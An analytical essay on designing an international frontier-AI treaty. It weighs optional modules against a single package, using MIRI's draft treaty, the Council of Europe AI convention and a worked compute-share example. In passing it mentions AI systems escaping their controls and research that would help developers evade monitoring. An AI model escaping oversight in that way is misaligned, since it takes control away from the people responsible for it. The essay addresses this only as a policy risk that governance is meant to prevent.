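- Chips: owners must move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility.
- Research: members must stop work that advances AI towards superintelligence or would help developers escape monitoring.
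- Outsiders: members must deny other states the chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes an agreement that the United States and China would govern through an Executive Council that decides unanimously, with other countries joining later. The limits would change conduct a great deal, since by 2025 developers had already trained about thirty models with more than ten times the proposed maximum.

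Scher and colleagues insist on including every country because they expect others to catch up quickly. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce a pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They cite the Convention's ban on blinding lasers as a precedent for outlawing a technology in advance, but they consider its wording too weak for AI because it does not stop anyone from testing such a device or making one by accident. They do not discuss states' right to decline the laser protocol, an option that would defeat the purpose of their own treaty.

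MIRI's approach is less rigid than its treaty text. Scher and colleagues expect separate agreements to cover different parts of the subject, as they do for nuclear weapons, and propose building up to the full treaty in stages. Both camps therefore foresee several instruments and differ mainly on whether a government may choose among them. MIRI holds that a state able to build superintelligence may not.

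Strict drafts also existed before MIRI's. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrows from the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons. No government has adopted any of these texts, and Scher and colleagues (2026) repeated in the conference version of their paper that the political will does not yet exist.

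### A choice of method in the Council of Europe's treaty

Governments have concluded one general treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has no optional protocols, but it lets a state choose how to carry out one of the treaty's duties.

Under Article 3, every party must apply the treaty to AI activities by public authorities and by companies acting on their behalf. Every party must also address the risks from other private actors, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures" to the same end. Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change the declaration at any time.

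The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists only three declarations. Norway will apply the treaty's obligations to private companies, and the European Union will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures. The United States, home to most of the best-known frontier developers, signed without a declaration and can choose between these approaches if it ratifies.

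In the legal analysis *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova argues that the setting of the negotiations affected how the treaty covers public authorities and private companies. The resulting flexibility is narrower than the weapons Convention's because every party must accept the duty concerning companies. But the phrase "other appropriate measures" is loose enough that a government could meet it by doing very little. Each party must report on its measures within two years, so the others can compare them.

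The treaty's scope limits its value for frontier AI more than this choice does. It excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A training run in a company's data centre would therefore often fall outside the treaty. Cass-Beggs and colleagues, writing before the treaty opened for signature, thought it could apply to the development of frontier models, but that reading depends on the exception for testing. Usefully, parties must still exchange information, "as appropriate", about significant risks, including those that arise in research.

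The treaty does not let states reduce their obligations through reservations, except for a limited reservation for federal states. This rules out anything like the American reservation on incendiary weapons.

The AI treaty was not in force in October 2026. It needs five ratifications, including three from members of the Council of Europe. Twenty states and the EU had signed it, among them Britain, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United States, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. Because the EU is not a member of the Council, at least three of the four remaining ratifications had to come from member states. The weapons Convention received twenty ratifications in just under 26 months, about the same time it took the AI treaty to receive one.

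Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, discusses why governments sign but do not ratify. Signing lets a government present itself as a supporter of the first binding AI treaty without immediately changing its laws. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the result "expressive hard law", a treaty that is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal. Ratification may need a vote in parliament and new legislation. It would also bring closer the treaty's conference of parties, which would interpret the text and monitor how states carry it out, and some governments may not want that.

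A signature has some legal effect, because under the law of treaties a signatory must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose before it ratifies. Flexible terms and wide exemptions helped to attract signatures but have not yet produced commitments. Two years is a short time for many parliaments to approve a treaty, so this is weak evidence about eventual membership.

### Which rules need every capable state

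Economists classify public goods by how individual contributions combine. Jack Hirshleifer's 1983 article *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* gave the best-known classification. An additive good is worth the sum of all the contributions. For example, each factory that cuts its emissions makes the air a little cleaner, whatever the others do. A weakest-link good is worth only as much as the smallest contribution. Hirshleifer imagined an island where each citizen maintains a stretch of sea wall, and the sea comes in wherever the wall is lowest. Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem, since the disease could have spread again from the last infected country. A best-shot good depends on the largest contribution, as when one laboratory finds a vaccine for everyone.

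The possible modules of an AI treaty fall into different classes.

| Possible module | What its effect depends on | If one capable state stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | The sum of members' reports | Members lose that state's reports but keep the rest |
| Shared evaluations | The number of systems that testers examine | That state's systems go untested |
| Safety research | The best results anyone shares | Members can still use each other's results |
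| Protection of models against theft | The least secure holder of a powerful model | Thieves can turn to that state's models |
| Limits on military use | Each pair of states | No promise binds that state and its rivals |
| Limits on training | The most dangerous system anyone trains | The limit delays the danger but may not prevent it |

Incident reporting suits a modular treaty best. Suppose ten governments agree to tell each other when an AI system escapes its controls or helps someone commit a serious crime. An eleventh member would add its own cases, and a state that declined would leave the ten no worse off. Contributions would be unequal, because a country with several frontier developers has more to report than one with none. Members can also keep the reports to themselves, which gives outsiders a reason to join.

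Shared evaluations work in much the same way. NYU CIC's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), written for a new United Nations forum, puts a global framework for evaluating frontier AI first among six possible outcomes of the talks. Each country that tests models by a common method makes the results more useful to the others. But if a developer's home country stays out, other governments learn less about that developer's systems, which may be the ones that worry them most.

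Limits on training are close to a weakest-link good, but only among states able to exceed the limit. A country with no large data centres could stay out today without much effect. The number of states that can exceed the limit may grow, however. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations now would take about 10²², a hundredth as many, after a little over four years. More states could then reach it, and a treaty that covered every capable state when it began would no longer do so.

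Parties to a weapons protocol can refuse to observe its limits against states that have not accepted it. A government cannot limit its AI training towards only some countries, because a dangerous system, once trained, endangers members and non-members alike. A party that accepts a training limit therefore cannot use this sanction against outsiders.

A training limit can still be useful if a capable state does not join. Scher and colleagues estimate that even an incomplete halt could gain between half a year and a couple of years, and safety researchers could use that time. But the delay is less useful if it also lets a less cautious developer take the lead.

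A state that accepts a limit has to accept its verification too. Scher and colleagues expect that, without inspections, the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. If verification were a separate option, a state could accept the limit, decline the inspections and still be listed as a member beside states that had accepted both. Its rivals would have little reason to believe it was complying, and some would probably stop observing the limit themselves.

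States could share information about their chips, or test inspection methods together, before they agree on any limit. MIRI's staged plan begins this way because inspectors need to know where the chips are before they can check how a data centre uses them, and because the inspection methods still need development.

### A training limit without the largest power

A count of members could mislead, as an example with invented figures shows. In a world of 100 states, State A holds 50 per cent of the computing power suitable for frontier training, State B holds 35 per cent, and five middle powers hold 2 per cent each. The other 93 states share the remaining 5 per cent, and none has more than 0.1 per cent.

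Suppose also that each percentage point of the world's compute lets a state do a training run ten times the size of the treaty's limit. State A could then do a training run 500 times the limit, State B 350 times and a middle power 20 times. The best-equipped small state could only just reach the limit.

Ninety states accept the limit, including State B and all the middle powers. State A declines, and so do nine small states with no frontier compute.

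| Members | Share of states | Share of pairs of states | Share of compute | Largest permitted run anywhere, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 500 |
| Ninety states, without A | 90% | 81% | 50% | 500 |
| A and B only | 2% | 0.02% | 85% | 20 |
| A, B and the five middle powers | 7% | 0.4% | 95% | 1 |

The treaty with ninety members would cover only half of the compute, and the largest training run that anyone could lawfully carry out would be as large as it was without a treaty. It would still look like a success by the measures that suit the weapons Convention, because it would bind nine in ten states and both states in four of every five pairs. A treaty with the right seven members would do much better.

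How much the ninety-member treaty reduces risk depends on what makes training dangerous. If the risk grows in proportion to the total compute available for runs above the limit, the treaty nearly halves it, because that compute falls from 95 to 50 per cent of the world's total. The number of states that could lawfully exceed the limit falls from seven to one. If the danger comes from the single most capable system, the treaty does not reduce it. People who expect many separate accidents and abuses should therefore value partial membership more than people who, like Scher and colleagues, fear that one superintelligent system could kill everyone.

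The table also leaves out how states and companies would respond. Developers in State B could build or rent data centres in State A. If half of State B's compute moved there, the share covered by the treaty would fall from 50 per cent to about a third. State B's government would also come under pressure to leave, because its rival would pull ahead while State B observed the limit.

A high share of compute can also be misleading because, as Scher and colleagues point out, the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips as well as their proportion. If the world's compute grew tenfold while every state's share stayed the same, the seven members would still hold 95 per cent, but the best-equipped small state could run ten times the limit.

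### The case for optional parts

The strongest reason to divide a treaty is that states can agree on some parts sooner than others. The United States and China might agree to exchange reports of dangerous incidents while they disagree completely about training limits. If the treaty were a package, the exchange would have to wait until they agreed on the limits too. Cass-Beggs and colleagues make this argument for protocols, which would let states settle urgent questions first and take longer over contentious ones. In 2024 they thought severe harms were possible within a few years, so they regarded delay itself as a danger.

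States could also add modules as the technology changes. Nobody writing a treaty in 2020 would have known which features of today's systems needed rules. Relying on amendments alone can be difficult. Under the Council of Europe's treaty, for example, an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it. Its preamble leaves room for further instruments on specific issues.

The weapons Convention is less encouraging on speed, because its parties have added no protocol since 2003. A frontier AI treaty would need a faster procedure than negotiation by consensus followed by ratification in each country. MIRI's draft handles change without modules. A technical body could update most definitions unless a member of the Executive Council vetoed the update, and in an emergency the director-general could change key thresholds for up to thirty days. That would be quick, but few parliaments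 would readily let an international official change a rule that binds their country's largest companies.

Optional parts can also bring in a reluctant power, as they did with the United States in 1995. An AI treaty could let a government join only for reporting and evaluation, and the officials and inspectors involved might build enough trust to discuss limits. But the United States took almost fourteen years to accept the protocol it had put off. If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a capability that first required a national effort would be within reach of an ordinary household computer after that long. A gradual approach would work for AI only if states took the steps much faster.

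### What the powers that matter would leave out

Governments that host the leading developers would give up the most under a training limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would cede the American lead in AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. A country without frontier developers would give up very little. If the limit were optional, the states most willing to accept it would therefore tend to be those whose acceptance mattered least, as with the ninety members in the example.

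The United States, Russia and China have accepted all five of the Convention's protocols, but none of these protocols required a great power to give up its main military advantage. Limits on frontier training might well require the two leading AI powers to give up something that large. The nuclear powers' refusal to join the treaty banning nuclear weapons is probably a closer comparison.

Joining can also look like a larger commitment than it is. A minister could announce that the country had joined the world's AI safety treaty after accepting only the module on reporting. Journalists and voters would have to check a table to see which modules the country had accepted, and few would. Governments already get some credit of this kind by signing the Council of Europe's treaty without ratifying it. A misleading list of members could do harm if it persuaded other states to relax their precautions.

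Separate modules also weaken bargaining between rich and poor countries. Three of the nine subjects that Cass-Beggs and colleagues list concern access, global public goods and the sharing of benefits. In a package, poorer states could accept inspections in return for those benefits. If every module were optional, many poorer states would accept the benefits but not the inspections, while the states expected to pay might decline the protocols on benefits. These choices would be reasonable for each government, but they would prevent the exchange.

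### Remedies and their costs

An AI treaty could have a compulsory core, as MARPOL does, but choosing what to put in it would be difficult. A core that both the United States and China would accept today would probably contain incident reporting and shared evaluations, which have the least need to be compulsory because they lose the least when some states don't join. If the core included a training limit, states could not join without accepting the measure that divides them most, and the treaty might take years to enter into force, as MARPOL did.

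A treaty could take a middle course modelled on the Council of Europe's approach to private companies. Every party would have to control training above a certain scale, but each could choose to do so through licensing, a legal ban, or restricting such runs to a public laboratory. Governments with very different legal systems could then accept the same duty. Compliance would be harder to judge, because inspectors would have to assess several national systems instead of one, and a state could easily present a weak licensing law as a strong one.

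Modules can also be linked, so that a state cannot accept a limit without the accompanying inspections. Governments that might have promised restraint but will not admit foreign inspectors would then stay out altogether. Inspections would also put trade secrets at risk. MIRI's draft tries to reduce that risk by having inspectors read sensitive data inside the developer's secure building.

Negotiators could link benefits to limits in the same way, giving a state access to shared AI infrastructure only if it accepted the training rules. This would attract countries that lack chips, but it would do little to attract State A in the example, which has half of the world's frontier compute and does not need the other states' data centres.

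Entry into force could depend on the participation of particular states. Naming them, as the nuclear test ban does, would risk the same long wait. A frontier AI treaty could instead adapt MARPOL's tonnage rule and require participating states to hold a set share of the world's frontier compute. A state with share *s* could then block the treaty by itself whenever the required share is larger than 1 − *s*. In the example, a threshold of 80 per cent would give both State A and State B a veto. At 60 per cent only State A would have a veto, because the others together hold only 50 per cent. At 50 per cent neither could block the treaty, but it could begin without State A, the largest AI power. MARPOL's rule avoided this trade-off because no single country had half of the world's ships.

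Someone would also have to measure the shares. Ship registers are public, but Scher and colleagues expect that finding the world's existing AI chips would take intelligence agencies, supply-chain records, power consumption data and whistleblowers.

A variation would avoid delaying the whole treaty. States could accept the training limit immediately but would have to observe it only once named rivals had accepted it too. Reporting and joint work on inspection methods would begin at once, as monitoring did under the test ban. The named rivals could still postpone the limit indefinitely, but their refusal would be public, and the limit would not bind the other members in the meantime.

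Trade limits on outsiders are the most forceful remedy. MIRI's draft would deny non-members advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Cass-Beggs and colleagues say that if AI advanced quickly without reliable controls, states would need to keep computing power from anyone outside the system. This is feasible for now because a few companies dominate the supply chain. According to MIRI, Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines TSMC uses.

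Such limits work against a state that has to import chips, but they would work poorly against the United States and, to a lesser extent, China, which already own large stocks or control part of the supply chain. If either stayed out, the others could not easily cut off its chip supply. Trade limits also encourage smuggling and give excluded countries a reason to build their own factories, which would eventually weaken the supply controls. Many governments would resent a rule that let two rich countries decide who may buy the most useful technology of the period.

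MIRI's draft goes further and lets members take narrow cyber or military action against a facility that is developing superintelligence if other methods fail. A non-member would not have consented to this. Chapter VII of the UN Charter, one precedent MIRI cites, leaves decisions on force to the Security Council, where China and the United States each have a veto. A treaty between some states cannot lawfully widen their right to use force against others. The clause might deter a small state, but governments might also conclude that a treaty meant to avert conflict would create a new reason for it.

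Exit rules matter whichever structure negotiators choose. A party may leave the Council of Europe's treaty on roughly three months' notice. That would be too short for a training limit, because a state could prepare a large run while still a member and start it soon after leaving. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice, and the departing state must cooperate with steps to ensure that it does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. That condition makes the draft much stricter than the weapons Convention, which also requires a year's notice, and would give a government that foresaw leaving a strong reason not to join.

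### AI diplomacy in late 2026

In September 2026 some governments and companies took steps on frontier AI that resemble the easier modules. On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

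An incident channel can be added to other measures, and neither government has to give up its lead to join. Two members are enough to make it useful, if they are the two that host most frontier development. MIRI's staged plan includes secure communication between American and Chinese officials as an early step, so the announcement fits even a strict programme. The two governments have not said that they intend to limit training.

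The White House accord of 29 September is further from a treaty. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes an agreement between the US government and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) on internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Robust Internal Control* (NDTV Profit, 2026). It binds no other country, and it does not show whether Washington would accept the same duties from an international body.

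Some company leaders have asked for more than this. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the essay, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

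The companies made a firm promise only on evaluators, which one company can adopt by itself. Coordination on speed is close to a weakest-link problem among companies, for the same reason that a training limit is among states. The disagreement between Zuckerberg and the others resembles State A's refusal on a smaller scale. Company leaders also have commercial reasons to favour rules that would bind their competitors. Their support may still matter, since a government that expects its own industry to object has an easy excuse for declining a limit.

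The political obstacles remain large. Trump vowed in late September never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026), and in November his government resisted binding rules even on autonomous weapons. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of AI treaty proposals, observed that many existing initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles, as do most of the steps taken in 2026.

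If governments opened negotiations on these terms, they could probably agree on modules for incident reporting and evaluation within a few years. They would have to decide at the same time whether to write the training limit and its inspections as a linked pair, even if no great power was ready to accept them. Even if nobody accepted the text at first, later governments could adopt it quickly after a serious accident. MIRI's plan suggests an intermediate measure: advance notice of major training runs, which states could exchange without limiting anyone's training.
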